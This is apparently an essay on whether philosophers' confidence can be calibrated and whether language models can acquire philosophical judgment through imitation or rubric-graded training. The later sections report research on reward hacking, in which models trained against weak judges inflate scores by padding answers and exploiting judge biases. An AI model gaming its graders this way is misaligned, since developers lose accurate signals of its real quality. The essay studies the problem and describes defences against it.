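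A person can also be coherent and wrong about nearly everything, like the astrologer in Larrick and Feiler's example. So checking for coherence can show that a philosopher's confidence needs correcting, but not that it is right.

### Predicting what other people think

Philosophers can find out the answers to some questions close to philosophy, such as what their colleagues believe. Alongside the 2009 survey, Bourget and Chalmers ran the Metasurvey, which asked philosophers to predict the survey's results. These are some of the average predictions by 216 philosophers from the leading departments surveyed. The percentages leave out "other" answers.

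| View | Predicted support | Actual support |
|---|---|---|
| Some statements are true by meaning alone | 50% | 71% |
| Scientific realism | 67% | 87% |
| One should flip the switch | 71% | 90% |
| Compatibilism | 57% | 69% |
| The mind is physical | 72% | 68% |
| Aesthetic value is subjective | 68% | 46% |

Individual predictions were off by about 15 points on average. On 4 of the 30 questions, the group was wrong about which view was most popular. On average, philosophers underestimated the popularity of their own views by 2.5 points, so they were not simply assuming that everyone agreed with them.

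Philosophers had learned surprisingly little about what their colleagues believe, despite spending their careers among them. Conferences and journals show them people arguing, and many who hold a common view may never write about it. Accurate predictions also brought little reward. PhilPapers, the website that hosted the survey, considered a prize for the best predictions but decided against it to avoid encouraging people to guess when they had no idea.

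The Metasurvey measured accuracy rather than calibration, because philosophers did not say how sure they were. A future version could ask each philosopher for ranges they are 80% sure contain the results. Organizers could then check whether about 80% of the ranges contained the results, and tell each philosopher how they did.

Philosophers did better at predicting the opinions of people without philosophical training. Dunaway, Edmonds and Manley (2013), in *The Folk Probably Do Think What You Think They Think*, asked them to predict the results of four experiments that other researchers had called surprising. In one, by Joshua Knobe, a company chairman starts a profitable programme that will also harm the environment, and says he doesn't care about the harm. In another version, the programme will help the environment, and he doesn't care about that either. People were more likely to say that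 he intentionally harmed the environment than that he intentionally helped it. About 79% of philosophers who had not heard of the experiment predicted this, choosing from three possible results. For the other experiments, between 84% and 93% were right.

Liao pointed out in *Are Philosophers Good Intuition Predictors?* that a philosopher working alone cannot rely on the majority of the profession. He reanalysed the data for the 237 people who had made at least three predictions. Only 48% got all of theirs right, and 36% got exactly one wrong. Doing better than chance is also poor evidence of special skill, because people with no relevant training can usually predict the results of psychology experiments better than chance.

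Even excellent predictions would not show that a philosopher understands intentional action. Someone could know exactly what people say about the chairman and be wrong about whether he harmed the environment intentionally. Skill at predicting people's answers and skill at judging the case may be correlated, since both draw on familiarity with how people use the word "intentionally". But measuring that correlation would require knowing which philosophers are right about the chairman.

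### Paying people to predict other experts

In *reciprocal scoring*, organizers divide skilled forecasters into two groups and pay each person for closely predicting the other group's median forecast. The payment doesn't depend on the outcome, so organizers can ask about the next century or policies that no government will try.

In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues tested the method on questions that would soon have answers. In early June 2021, 1,284 people forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, such as oil prices and new COVID-19 cases. The researchers offered one group $100 prizes for the most accurate forecasts, and a second group the same prizes for the forecasts closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. They awarded the control group's prizes at random. The table shows the median error of each group's central forecasts. Zero is the control group's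 average error, and lower numbers are better.

| What earned the prize | Median error, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Luck (control group) | −0.34 |
| Accuracy | −0.53 |
| Closeness to the superforecasters | −0.52 |

The two groups that had a goal did about equally well. On a second measure, which used the whole range of each person's forecasts, the group rewarded for accuracy did slightly better. The 17 superforecasters were more accurate than either group on the main measure, with a median score of −0.87.

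Karger and colleagues then asked two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters to estimate how 13 policies, including combinations of policies, would affect American deaths from COVID-19. The forecasters' estimates largely converged. The researchers think the forecasters' recommendations hold up well in hindsight, but nobody can observe how many people would have died under a policy the country did not adopt.

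People could also win the prize by agreeing on a bad answer. Suppose three forecasters estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win only if they all agree. They could all say 0 without any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling. In each case, nobody could gain by changing their answer alone. To rule out the lazy answers, Karger and colleagues assume that at least one forecaster will work hard, that the others know this, and that everyone expects careful work to lead to the same answer.

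Philosophers often cannot make the last of these assumptions. A dualist who works hard on consciousness does not expect careful physicalists to end up agreeing with her. If a panel paid her to predict other philosophers' median confidence in physicalism, she would do best to set aside her own arguments and rely on what she knows about her colleagues. Her task would be much like the one in the Metasurvey, with a prize for accuracy added.

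Karger and colleagues discuss a related problem, where a forecaster has information she expects the other team to miss. They propose using large teams. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, there is a 0.5% chance that all of them miss it. Large teams do not help the dualist, whose colleagues may have read her argument many times and still reject it.

The method also depends on who is on the panel. In the experiment, participants tried to match the forecasts of people who had already been accurate on other questions. An organizer could choose philosophers for their publications or reputation, but not for a record of correct answers about consciousness.

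Reciprocal scoring could be more useful for smaller judgments. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) also suggests scoring people on how well they predict which explanations other forecasters will find insightful. A philosopher could predict which objections a panel will find serious and learn the result within days. She would become a better judge of arguments only to the extent that the panel judges them well.

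### The Bayesian truth serum

In 2004 Drazen Prelec proposed a way to reward honest answers when nobody can check them, which he called the *Bayesian truth serum*. Each person answers a question and also predicts how many people will give each answer. People then receive an *information score* for the answer they gave:

information score = ln(actual share / predicted share)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the predicted share is an average of everyone's predictions (a geometric average in Prelec's formula). If 40% of people give an answer with a predicted share of 25%, each of them scores ln(0.40/0.25), or 0.47. If the other 60% give an answer with a predicted share of 75%, they each score ln(0.60/0.75), or −0.22. So an answer scores well when it is more common than people predicted, even if only a minority gave it. A separate score rewards people for accurate predictions.

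The method encourages honesty because people's own opinions affect what they expect others to think. Suppose everyone starts out believing that either 60% or 20% of philosophers find a certain argument convincing, with both possibilities equally likely. A philosopher who finds it convincing has some evidence for the higher figure and should expect that 50% do, while one who doesn't should expect 33%. The convinced philosopher therefore expects her answer to be more common than the average prediction. If everyone else is honest, she can expect an information score of 0.11 for telling the truth and −0.19 for lying.

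*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* reports experiments in which people said whether they recognized brand names and scientific terms, a third of which were made up. The scoring heavily penalized people for claiming to recognize the made-up items, and people answered more truthfully when their pay depended on their scores.

Prelec's mathematical result assumes a large group whose members start with the same expectations about how opinions are distributed. It also assumes that people who give the same honest answer draw the same conclusion from it about everyone else. These assumptions are doubtful for philosophers. A philosopher who trained in a department full of dualists and one who has never met a dualist will have different estimates of how common dualism is in the profession, even if they hold the same view.

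More importantly, the serum rewards philosophers for answering honestly, not for being right. Honest answers might be useful where philosophers defend views in print that they do not believe, but an anonymous survey already gives them little reason to lie.

In 2017, Prelec and two co-authors suggested getting closer to the truth by choosing the answer that is more popular than people predicted, even if most people reject it. For example, many Americans wrongly think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Those who know it is Harrisburg also know that others will make this mistake, so they predict that "Philadelphia" will be a common answer. "Harrisburg" then turns out to be more popular than the average prediction.

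This rule would favour the Metasurvey's view that aesthetic value is objective, because 54% of philosophers held it and the average prediction was only 32%. But philosophers may simply have misjudged their colleagues' views. In the Pennsylvania example, the people who are right know something the others don't, and that knowledge also lets them predict the common mistake. Nothing in the survey suggests that philosophers who think aesthetic value is objective have such knowledge.

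### Does calibration carry over?

Perhaps philosophers could practise calibration on questions with answers and then apply the skill to questions without them. The evidence that calibration training transfers is mixed even among questions with answers. Moore and colleagues describe two earlier studies of such training, one of which gave people 22 testing sessions of an hour each. People improved in both studies, but the benefit faded and did not extend far beyond the kind of task they had practised. The benefit of the Good Judgment Project's training lasted longer and extended to a wide variety of political and economic questions, but all of these involved forecasting events.

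AI models provide some more encouraging evidence. Researchers trained a language model with 8 billion parameters on forecasting questions and tested it on events from May to August 2025. Its accuracy and calibration were competitive with those of much larger models. The training also improved its calibration on several other kinds of test, so some of what it learned about when to be confident applied beyond forecasting. But the researchers could measure this improvement only because those tests also had answers.

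The habit of doubting one's first answer might carry over to philosophy, and so might averaging opinions, which is close to what Elga recommends. Knowing *how much* to doubt is less likely to carry over. A forecaster who learns that her 90% claims about elections come true 80% of the time can lower her confidence in them by 10 points. She has no reason to think the same correction is right for her claims about free will, where she might be overconfident by 40 points or not at all.

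Researchers could test part of this without knowing any philosophical answers. They could give some philosophers, chosen at random, an hour of calibration training, and later ask both the trained and untrained philosophers how confident they are about questions that divide the profession. If both groups were evenly split and still 80% confident, both would be overconfident by at least 30 points, and the training would have made no difference. If the trained philosophers were evenly split but only 60% confident, the training would have removed at least 20 points of overconfidence. Nobody seems to have run this experiment. It could show whether training makes philosophers as a group less overconfident, but not whether those who became less confident were the ones who were wrong.

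## Do language models pick up philosophical judgment from the texts they imitate?

In its first stage of training, a language model gets a correction after every word it predicts, including every word of the philosophy in its training data. This is more feedback than any philosopher has ever had, but all of it concerns what an author wrote, so a model could become very good at predicting what philosophers write without becoming good at philosophy.

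### What predicting text rewards

Developers usually score each prediction with a logarithm:

penalty = −ln(p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the word the author used. The penalty is zero when p is 1 and grows as p falls. Suppose many texts contain the phrase "free will and determinism are", and 60% of them continue with "compatible" and 40% with "incompatible". The model's average penalty depends on its prediction as follows.

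| Probability given to "compatible" | Average penalty |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.67 |
| 90% | 0.98 |
| 10% | 1.42 |

The model does best by predicting 60%, whether or not compatibilism is true. Like the Brier score, this scoring rule rewards calibration, but the model becomes calibrated about what writers will say. The philosophers who predicted their colleagues' answers in the Metasurvey had a similar task.

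Suppose the model writes its own answers and gives each one as often as its sources did. It will be right as often as its sources are on average, so it cannot beat the best of them. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proved this for an idealized model with unlimited data, whose sources all write about the same questions.

### How judgment could come along with prediction

Philosophers publish objections, replies and sometimes retractions as well as conclusions, and a model trained on their texts has to predict all of these. One example is Isaiah Berlin's objection to A. J. Ayer's test of meaningfulness. After "The Absolute is lazy", a model that could follow the logic would predict a premise linking the Absolute's laziness to something observable. When Berlin supplied one, that model would get a smaller penalty than a model that had learned only the style of philosophy and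 predicted some scholarly-sounding sentence. Training therefore favours whatever helps the model follow an argument, even though no one labels which arguments are sound.

Chess provides some evidence that this can happen. Zhang and colleagues trained small models on written records of chess games. The models learned to play without ever seeing a board or being given the rules, and one model's internal representation of a game reflected which side had the advantage. Predicting the next move had apparently led it to keep track of the position.

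Logic resembles chess in this respect, because whether a step follows does not depend on who wrote it. It is less clear what a model would have to track to predict a philosopher's view of free will. Information about the philosopher's teachers and earlier papers might help more than the correct answer to whether people have free will.

A language model can predict a famous objection from memory because thousands of texts repeat it, so training does little to teach it to find flaws unless the argument is unfamiliar. Training also requires it to predict bad philosophy as well as good. If a confused student is about to make an irrelevant objection, the best prediction is an irrelevant objection. A model might therefore be able to tell good objections from bad ones and still write bad ones when the preceding text resembles a poor essay.

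### The denoising argument

A model can give an answer more or less often than its sources did. Developers can adjust a setting called *temperature*, which controls how strongly the model favours likely answers. At a temperature of 1, the model chooses answers in proportion to their probabilities. At 0.5, the usual formula squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 100%. If the right answer has a probability of 60% and four wrong answers have 10% each, the right answer's probability rises to 90%. Near zero, the model almost always gives its most likely answer.

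This is the basis of the denoising argument that a model can remove its sources' mistakes if those mistakes differ from source to source. The table shows how often a model would be right about a point if it had perfectly learned what its sources say.

| What the sources say | Answers in proportion | Always the likeliest answer |
|---|---|---|
| 60% are right, and the rest make scattered mistakes | 60% | 100% |
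| 30% are right, and the rest are spread evenly over seven mistakes | 30% | 100% |
| 40% are right, and 60% make the same mistake | 40% | 0% |

In the first row, a writer who is right about 60% of such points does much worse than the model. The second row shows that the right answer does not need a majority. But in the third row the model is always wrong, and more text from the same sources would not help.

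Zhang and colleagues tested the argument with games from Lichess, a chess website that rates players by their results. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000 and another only on games by players rated up to 1300. At a temperature of 0.001, where a model almost always chooses the most likely move, both played at about 1500. Weak players often play reasonably until they blunder, and different players blunder in different ways, so choosing the most likely move avoids many of their blunders. Lowering the temperature helped a lot in a few positions but only a little in most others.

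A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass them. The researchers suggest that these players' moves varied too little. Someone rated 1000 may play like a 1500-rated player who makes random slips, but someone rated 1500 does not play like a 2000-rated player who does. The researchers' measurements fit this explanation, since the stronger players' moves varied less in common positions. They also stress that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions human experts could not.

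Something similar may be true of philosophy. Students who misread Gettier's paper probably misread it in different ways, and a model trained on their essays might explain it better than any of them. Professional philosophers make fewer careless mistakes, so a larger share of their mistakes may be ones they have in common. In 1965, a model trained on recent journals would probably have answered every time that Quine had refuted essentialism. Twenty years later, one trained the same way might have defended essentialism just as consistently.

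Philosophical answers are also harder to count than chess moves. A chess move has one standard notation, but philosophers can express the same view in many ways. The most likely sentence may therefore express a minority view whose supporters all word it the same way.

### When most people share the mistake

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways besides denoising that a model can surpass its sources: *skill selection* and *skill generalization*.

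Skill selection can work even when most people share a mistake, if those who know better write more about the subject. Suppose nine philosophers each write one passage that misreads a theorem in logic in the same way, while one logician explains the theorem correctly in twenty papers. Then 20 of the 29 passages are correct, so a model that gives the most likely answer will be right.

Abreu and colleagues tested this by inventing a world of fictional people and places, so that a model could not already know the facts. They simulated experts who were right about some facts and wrong about others, and trained a small language model on what the experts wrote. Even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts, the model became almost perfectly accurate, as long as there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about what they knew. It did worse when they wrote more about what they didn't know.

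The philosophers who write most about a question do not always agree with the rest of the profession. Philosophers of religion, for example, are far more likely than other philosophers to believe in God. A model trained to imitate their writing will pick up their views whether those views reflect knowledge or bias, because the training works the same way in both cases.

Skill generalization means combining knowledge from different sources. One expert might know who wrote a book and another where that person was born, but neither alone can say where the book's author was born. Abreu and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model on such facts and tested it on questions that no single expert could answer. The model recalled almost all the separate facts, but combined them correctly only 34% of the time, compared with 20% for a simple guessing strategy. When it wrote out the intermediate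 step, it was right more than 60% of the time.

The possibility that a model could link ideas from different texts is the most interesting one for philosophy, because a model is trained on far more of the subject than any philosopher has read. It might link an argument about causation to a problem in ethics that the argument solves, even if no one has worked on both. But the experiment tested whether a model could link two facts, whereas a philosopher who links claims from different debates also has to judge whether they are true.

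### What models answer when surveyed

David Freeborn, a philosopher at Northeastern University, gave various AI models the 2020 survey by Bourget and Chalmers. According to Northeastern University's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?*, the models often agreed with each other on questions that divide philosophers. This surprised him because companies market models such as Claude and Grok as having different outlooks.

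One possible explanation comes from the denoising argument. If 55% of the relevant texts favour a view, models that give their most likely answers will all favour it. But this cannot be the whole explanation if the relevant texts are those of professional philosophers, because the models sometimes departed from the profession's preferences, for example by favouring vegetarian or vegan diets over eating meat. Freeborn also noticed that the models' answers tended to match the views of effective altruists, who try to find the most effective ways of doing good, and of people who model good reasoning on probability theory.

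Freeborn suggests that the training texts and the companies' instructions to the models may be responsible. Later training may also matter. The Kempner Institute's *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models* reports that training on human or AI preferences made models' answers less varied in the two areas tested, one of which was the colours people associate with words. The problem may be shrinking, since *Epistemic Diversity and Knowledge Collapse in Large Language Models* found that newer models give more varied information than older ones, though still less varied information than a web search.

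Several models that agree about free will should not count as several independent opinions, whatever the cause of their agreement. The Decoder, an AI news site, describes research on models that converge on the same answers to open-ended questions, and says that combining models may therefore not add variety. If their answers are highly correlated, agreement among five models may be little more evidence than the answer of one.

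Freeborn's survey measures which views models express, not how well they reason, because a model can choose "physicalism" for a good reason, a bad reason or none. Freeborn hesitates to call the answers beliefs, because models often play a role that the prompt suggests and may change their answers under pressure in a conversation. *How different LLMs answered PhilPapers 2020 survey* reports an informal run of the same survey in which five earlier models were asked how they would answer *if they had opinions*, wording that could encourage them to make opinions up.

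### Steady answers without insight

Imitation makes it hard to interpret a test of whether a model's verdicts change with the order of the cases, as philosophers' verdicts do. In the experiment by Schwitzgebel and Cushman, most people rated pushing the hiker worse than flipping the switch in both orders, but the majority was smaller among those who read Push first. A model that reproduced these answers in proportion would show the same order effect, while one that always gave the most likely answer would rate pushing worse in both orders and so show no order effect.

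The second model would be steadier than professional philosophers, but it would understand no more about the trolley problem than the first.

Language models do not always respond as people do. In *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024) repeated 14 psychology studies with GPT-3.5, a model now several generations old. Of the eight studies they could analyse, the model reproduced the original result in three. So researchers cannot assume that a model shares people's biases, or that it has no others.

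Models that agree on survey questions can also behave differently when given a task. The Decoder's *Same prompt different morals how frontier AI models diverge on ethical dilemmas* describes Philosophy Bench, a set of 100 everyday dilemmas by Benedict Brady. In one, a sales executive demands confidential customer data before a deadline. Claude refused tasks rather than lie, while Grok did almost anything users asked. These models were presumably trained on many of the same books, so the difference probably comes more from later training than from the texts they imitated.

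In Philosophy Bench, three AI models judge by majority vote whether a response leans toward duty or toward good outcomes. The resulting score describes the tested model's moral tendencies. A high score in either direction is not evidence of good judgment, because philosophers disagree about when duty should give way to outcomes.

### Imitating particular philosophers

In *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, Shi and Haupt (2026) gave seven models the profiles of 277 real philosophers, including their specialties and where they earned their doctorates, and had the models answer survey questions as each philosopher would. The real philosophers' answers varied 1.4 to 2.4 times as much as the models' imitations. The models also exaggerated how much specialists in the same field agree.

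Shi and Haupt conclude that models create an artificial consensus. That is a fair warning to anyone who wants to use a model in place of a survey, but it does not show that the models have failed to learn that philosophers disagree. The researchers set the temperature to zero, so a model that gives each of the 277 philosophers a 60% chance of being a compatibilist will answer that all 277 are. Similarly, a model that has learned that most specialists in the philosophy of religion believe in God may answer that every one of them does. Asking the models for probabilities would show how much of the missing variety comes from the temperature setting.

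Shi and Haupt also trained one of the models on philosophers' actual answers to the 2009 survey. It became better at reproducing which views go together, but its answers became even less varied.

*Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025) describes a similar method, in which a model impersonates 535 people who had rated their agreement with 30 philosophical statements. Such studies measure how closely a model's answers resemble people's answers. A model that matched all 535 people perfectly would also reproduce their mistakes and contradict itself wherever they disagreed.

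The best-known experiment of this kind used longer answers. Eric Schwitzgebel and his colleagues gave GPT-3, a model from 2020, additional training on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They then asked both Dennett and the model ten philosophical questions (*Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, 2023). For each question, participants saw Dennett's answer alongside four from the model and tried to pick out his.

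| Participants | How often they chose Dennett's answer |
|---|---|
| Experts on Dennett | 51% |
| Readers of philosophy blogs | 48% |
| People without a philosophical background | Close to chance |
| Chance | 20% |

The researchers had expected the experts to succeed 80% of the time. Their score of 51% is what they would get by recognizing Dennett's answer about 39% of the time and guessing otherwise. So a model that is primitive by current standards could often write a paragraph that experts on Dennett mistook for his.

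This result does not mean that the model could do philosophy as well as Dennett. The experts were looking for the answer most typical of him, and he had already published his views on many subjects. An answer can sound like Dennett and contain a bad argument, and experts might recognize that an answer isn't his because its argument is better than the one he would give. The experiment shows that even experts may be unable to tell from a short answer whether its author has philosophical skill or has only learned to sound like a skilled philosopher.

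### Students imitate too

Examiners have the same difficulty with students. An undergraduate can write that Smith's belief is "true only by luck" because the lecturer said so, and nobody can tell from that sentence whether the student understands it. Nearly all philosophers began by reading admired papers, adopting the standard verdicts and writing essays in the style of their teachers. If this is how they acquire their skill, it is not obvious why a model could not acquire some of it by imitation too.

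Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* argues that AI systems could become competent philosophers. It notes that people know many things nobody can verify directly, so learning evidently does not always require an answer key. It adds that philosophers rarely need physical experiments, so AI systems might progress quickly once they are good at philosophy. The first point is a good reply to anyone who thinks philosophical learning is impossible without verification. But the developmental challenge also raises doubts about human philosophers. If they have not learned to judge theories of free will accurately, an AI that successfully imitates them will not judge those theories accurately either.

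Students also do more than imitate. A student who repeats that Smith was merely lucky may have to answer someone who asks why luck matters, and a memorized phrase will not help for long. Nobody questions a model about its predictions during the first stage of training. It does read many exchanges in which one philosopher presses another, and it has to predict the replies. But it only has to assign those replies a high probability, whereas the philosopher who wrote them had to work out what to say. However, a model reads far more of these exchanges than any student could, and predicting so many different replies may be impossible without learning something about what makes a reply good.

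Imitation is also a sensible starting point for the AI systems Carlsmith wants, since a system must know people's ideas to extend them. But even a perfect record of what people have written does not contain their judgments about situations they have never considered.

### Problems with no text to copy

To tell skill from imitation, researchers need problems that a model cannot solve by repeating a familiar answer. Newcomb's problem, which Forethought uses as an example of a question that needs no experiment, shows how this might work. A very reliable predictor has put $1,000 in a transparent box. If it predicted that you would take only a second, closed box, it put $1 million in that one; otherwise, it left that box empty. You can take the closed box or both.

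If the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who take only the closed box get $990,000 on average, while those who take both get $11,000. Some philosophers therefore recommend taking only the closed box. Others reply that the money is already in the closed box or it isn't, so taking both always gets you $1,000 more than taking only the closed one.

A model that explains this dispute correctly shows knowledge of the literature. Its choice of boxes shows which side it favours, and nobody can mark that choice right or wrong without taking a side. But if the predictor only tosses a coin, taking the closed box yields $500,000 on average and taking both yields $501,000, so both sides recommend taking both. A model that still recommends one box has probably recognized the original problem and repeated a well-known answer to it. Variations like this can test whether a model understands the theories,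 but they can't test whether it can choose between them.

Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* sets a more demanding standard, *normative competence*, defined as the ability to recognize, understand and act on reasons. Its author, a philosopher, argues that current models are closer to some aspects of moral competence than people generally believe. A survey of views cannot test normative competence because it does not record what a model treats as a reason or whether the model would respond to a different one.

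Researchers could ask models and philosophers to write papers on unfamiliar problems, and have specialists grade them without knowing who wrote which. Nobody seems to have published such a test. It would be harder to pass by imitation than a multiple-choice survey, although graders might still reward a paper for sounding like others they admire.

Problems from the history of philosophy can be graded with less reliance on the grader's taste. Developers could train a model only on texts written before 1963 and ask it to assess the definition of knowledge as justified true belief. Those texts would include Russell's stopped clock example, but also work by many philosophers who saw no problem with the definition. A model that gave the most likely verdict based on its sources would probably accept the definition. A model that described a counterexample like Gettier's, and explained why it matters,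 would have found a problem that nearly all its sources missed. The developers should also test the model on some definitions that have survived decades of criticism, because a model that objected to every definition would also object to this one.

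## Can an AI be trained in philosophy without an answer key?

Training a model to predict text does not directly reward it for improving on the philosophy it has read. In mathematics, developers get further with verifiable rewards. Suppose a model tries a hard problem 16 times and reaches the right answer once. A program checks each attempt against the known answer, and training then makes reasoning like that in the successful attempt more likely. After thousands of problems, the model may solve ones it used to fail almost every time. This kind of training has contributed a lot to AI models' rapid recent progress in mathematics and coding, and *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes it as highly effective in both.

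Suppose the model writes 16 essays on free will, and one of them contains an important new argument. No program can pick out that essay, so developers need another way to score the essays.

### Graders and rubrics

Philosophers could mark the essays, but this would be very slow. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a small model on about 20,000 medical questions and had it write 16 answers to each. At that scale, a philosopher who needed half an hour per essay would take 160,000 hours to mark all 320,000 essays, or about 80 years of full-time work.

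Developers therefore usually leave most of the marking to a model judge. One common kind learns from examples to predict which of two answers people will prefer. According to Gunjal and colleagues, these judges tend to rely on superficial features such as length. *RubricArmor* (2026) reports a 2023 finding by Leo Gao and colleagues that training against such a judge for too long makes answers worse according to a more trustworthy judge.

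A *rubric*, which is a list of things a good answer should do, gives the judge less freedom. Gunjal and colleagues used rubrics as follows:

1. A strong AI model reads a question and a reference answer, and writes 7 to 20 criteria for that question.
2. Each criterion gets a weight, such as 1 if it is essential, 0.7 if it is important and 0.3 if it is optional.
3. A model judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion.
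4. The reward is the total weight of the criteria met, divided by the total weight of all the criteria.

A verifiable reward is the special case with a single criterion, that the answer matches the known one. A short rubric for the question "Is knowledge justified true belief?" might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Describes a justified true belief that is not knowledge | 1 |
| Explains why the person lacks knowledge | 1 |
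| Considers how a defender of the definition could reply | 0.7 |
| Mentions a later theory of knowledge | 0.3 |

An essay that does everything except explain why the person lacks knowledge would get 2 out of 3, or about 0.67.

Gunjal and colleagues also had the judge read the rubric and give the whole answer a single mark, which worked better overall. They compared several training methods on HealthBench, a test that grades medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians.

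| Training method | Score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| A judge marks each answer from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| A judge compares each answer with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubrics that a model wrote without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Rubrics that people wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubrics that a model wrote with reference answers | 35.9% |

These results are encouraging for philosophy, because many of the medical questions also had no single correct answer. But the rubrics worked best when they were written with either medical expertise or a good reference answer. For the question about knowledge, Gettier's paper could serve as that reference. For free will, any reference essay will defend a disputed view, and if the rubric rewards arguments for that view, the model will learn to take a side that may be wrong. The rubric could instead reward only what good essays on every side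 have in common, such as a fair statement of the best objection. Two essays with opposite conclusions could then both get full marks. Gunjal and colleagues also found that applying the same general criteria to every question worked less well than writing criteria for each one. A neutral rubric for free will could still list the arguments an essay should discuss, but it could not specify which of them succeed.

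### Learning to please the judge

In the main HealthBench comparisons, Gunjal and colleagues used a small model, GPT-4o-mini, both to train their models and to grade the results. The trained models might have learned to get high grades from GPT-4o-mini rather than to give better medical advice. This cannot fully explain their results, since they also did 7% better on a multiple-choice science test than models trained with simple 1-to-10 marks. But Mahmoud and colleagues, also at Scale AI, later showed that the worry was justified.

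The researchers trained models with a single judge and then had three stronger AI models check its decisions. For criteria that the judge had only just begun to credit, they counted how many of the credits all three checkers rejected. The weak judge was again GPT-4o-mini.

| Subject | Newly credited criteria rejected, weak judge | Newly credited criteria rejected, strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21% throughout |
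| Science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28% throughout |

With the weak judge, the training scores kept rising after the answers had stopped improving. The medical model improved on HealthBench for a while, then lost a quarter of its gain. Developers call this *reward hacking*, which means that the model increases its reward without doing what the reward was supposed to encourage. The models in these experiments were small, but the pattern in medicine was much the same with models two and four times the size.

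Mahmoud and colleagues sorted more than 53,000 of the judges' mistakes into three roughly equal groups. Judges gave credit for meeting only part of a criterion, for claims the answer never made, and for discussing the right topic without making the right point. A judge of philosophy essays might make the same mistakes, for example by deciding that an essay "explains why the person lacks knowledge" because the word "luck" appears in it. The strong judge made only about a seventh as many mistakes as the weak one, but in nearly the same proportions. If different judges tend to be misled by the same things, their agreement is weaker evidence that an essay is good.

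A better judge also cannot correct a bad rubric. Even after the model was trained with the strong judge, judges who used the rubrics preferred its new answers, while judges without rubrics preferred its earlier ones. Training had made the answers more complete, but less accurate, concise and relevant. The rubrics mostly rewarded including things, which a model can do by writing more. A model trained this way on philosophy might add so many distinctions, objections and replies to its essays that the main argument is hard to find.

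*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses the problem as an equation:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

The judge's bias includes a preference for long answers, flattery, and answers that say how well they meet the requirements. Suppose one essay has a quality of 6 and gains nothing from bias, while another has a quality of 5 and gains 2 points. The judge scores the worse essay higher, 7 to 6, and training makes essays like it more common. Medical researchers can estimate the bias by comparing the judge's scores with those of physicians, who have learned partly from seeing what happens to patients. Philosophers could also catch a model that pads its essays. But if they share the judge's preference for a certain kind of argument, comparing scores will not reveal that this preference is a bias.

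Researchers have found ways to make rubrics harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) ignores a random selection of criteria at each step of training, so that the model never practises against the same list for long. Ignoring 30% to 50% of the criteria worked best. *RubricArmor* looks for defects in a rubric and repairs them before training starts. These methods help against padding and empty phrases, but they do not help if the people who wrote the rubric are wrong about philosophy. A rubric written in 1965 might have given credit for rejecting essentialism, and a model could have met that criterion without any trickery.

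### Does training on checkable problems carry over?

A model that becomes good enough at mathematics, science and forecasting might also become good at philosophy. If so, developers may not need to grade philosophy.

*Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, a post from 2026, derives an argument for this from Williamson's view that philosophy is a science much like the others:

1. Philosophy differs from other sciences no more than they differ from one another, and has no fundamentally different method.
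2. Like other sciences, it advances through many small contributions, not through a few visionary leaps.
3. So if AI systems can do the work of the other sciences, they can do philosophy too.

The post's author nonetheless thinks that Wei Dai, who has written about AI and philosophy for many years, is more likely to be right. Dai points out that we understand how mathematics and science work much better than how philosophy works. Mathematicians have formal logic, and there is a mathematical theory of how to learn from evidence, but nobody has anything similar for philosophy. This difference might explain why training works so well in the other fields, and Williamson's supporters need to account for it. Even if the methods are similar, philosophers usually can't test their theories by experiment as scientists can.

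Evidence from AI training is mixed. OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model trained to reason at length before answering, improved on its predecessor much more in calculus and chemistry than in English exams that consist largely of free writing. Training methods have changed a lot since then. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of research on rubrics, describes a study in which researchers used verifiable rewards for problems with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended questions. The combination did better than either alone. If training on checkable problems had carried over completely to open-ended questions, adding rubrics should have made little difference.

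Gunjal and colleagues found some transfer in the opposite direction, with models trained on rubrics improving on multiple-choice science questions. The model trained on forecasting questions also became better calibrated on other tests. These results make it reasonable to expect some general improvement from training, but both tested for it using questions with known answers.

Verifiable rewards can also teach bad reasoning. A program that checks only the final answer gives full marks to a model that, like Gettier's Smith, was right for the wrong reason. In mathematics, a model that often reasons badly will usually fail on other problems. But if training on mathematics is meant to teach the sound reasoning that philosophy needs, rewarding only answers is an indirect way to do it. The survey describes researchers who add rubrics that penalize faulty steps, which should help.

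Researchers could test how much training in mathematics carries over to the parts of philosophy that can be checked. They could train one copy of a model on mathematics and leave another as it was, then give both unfamiliar philosophical arguments, half of them with an invalid step added. If the first copy found more of the errors without raising more false alarms, it would have learned something useful for philosophy. But the test would not show whether the model had become better at choosing between theories.

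### A ladder of graders

Matthew Adelstein, a philosophy blogger who wrote the guest essay on AI and philosophy for Forethought, thinks current models are worse at philosophy than doctoral students but better than most undergraduates. He suggests a way to take them further:

1. Philosophers grade models on how well they reason, not on whether they reach the conclusions the philosophers favour.
2. Developers train the models to earn better grades, until they are somewhat better than most philosophers.
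3. These models grade the next generation of models, which become better still.
4. The process repeats for as long as each generation can grade the next.

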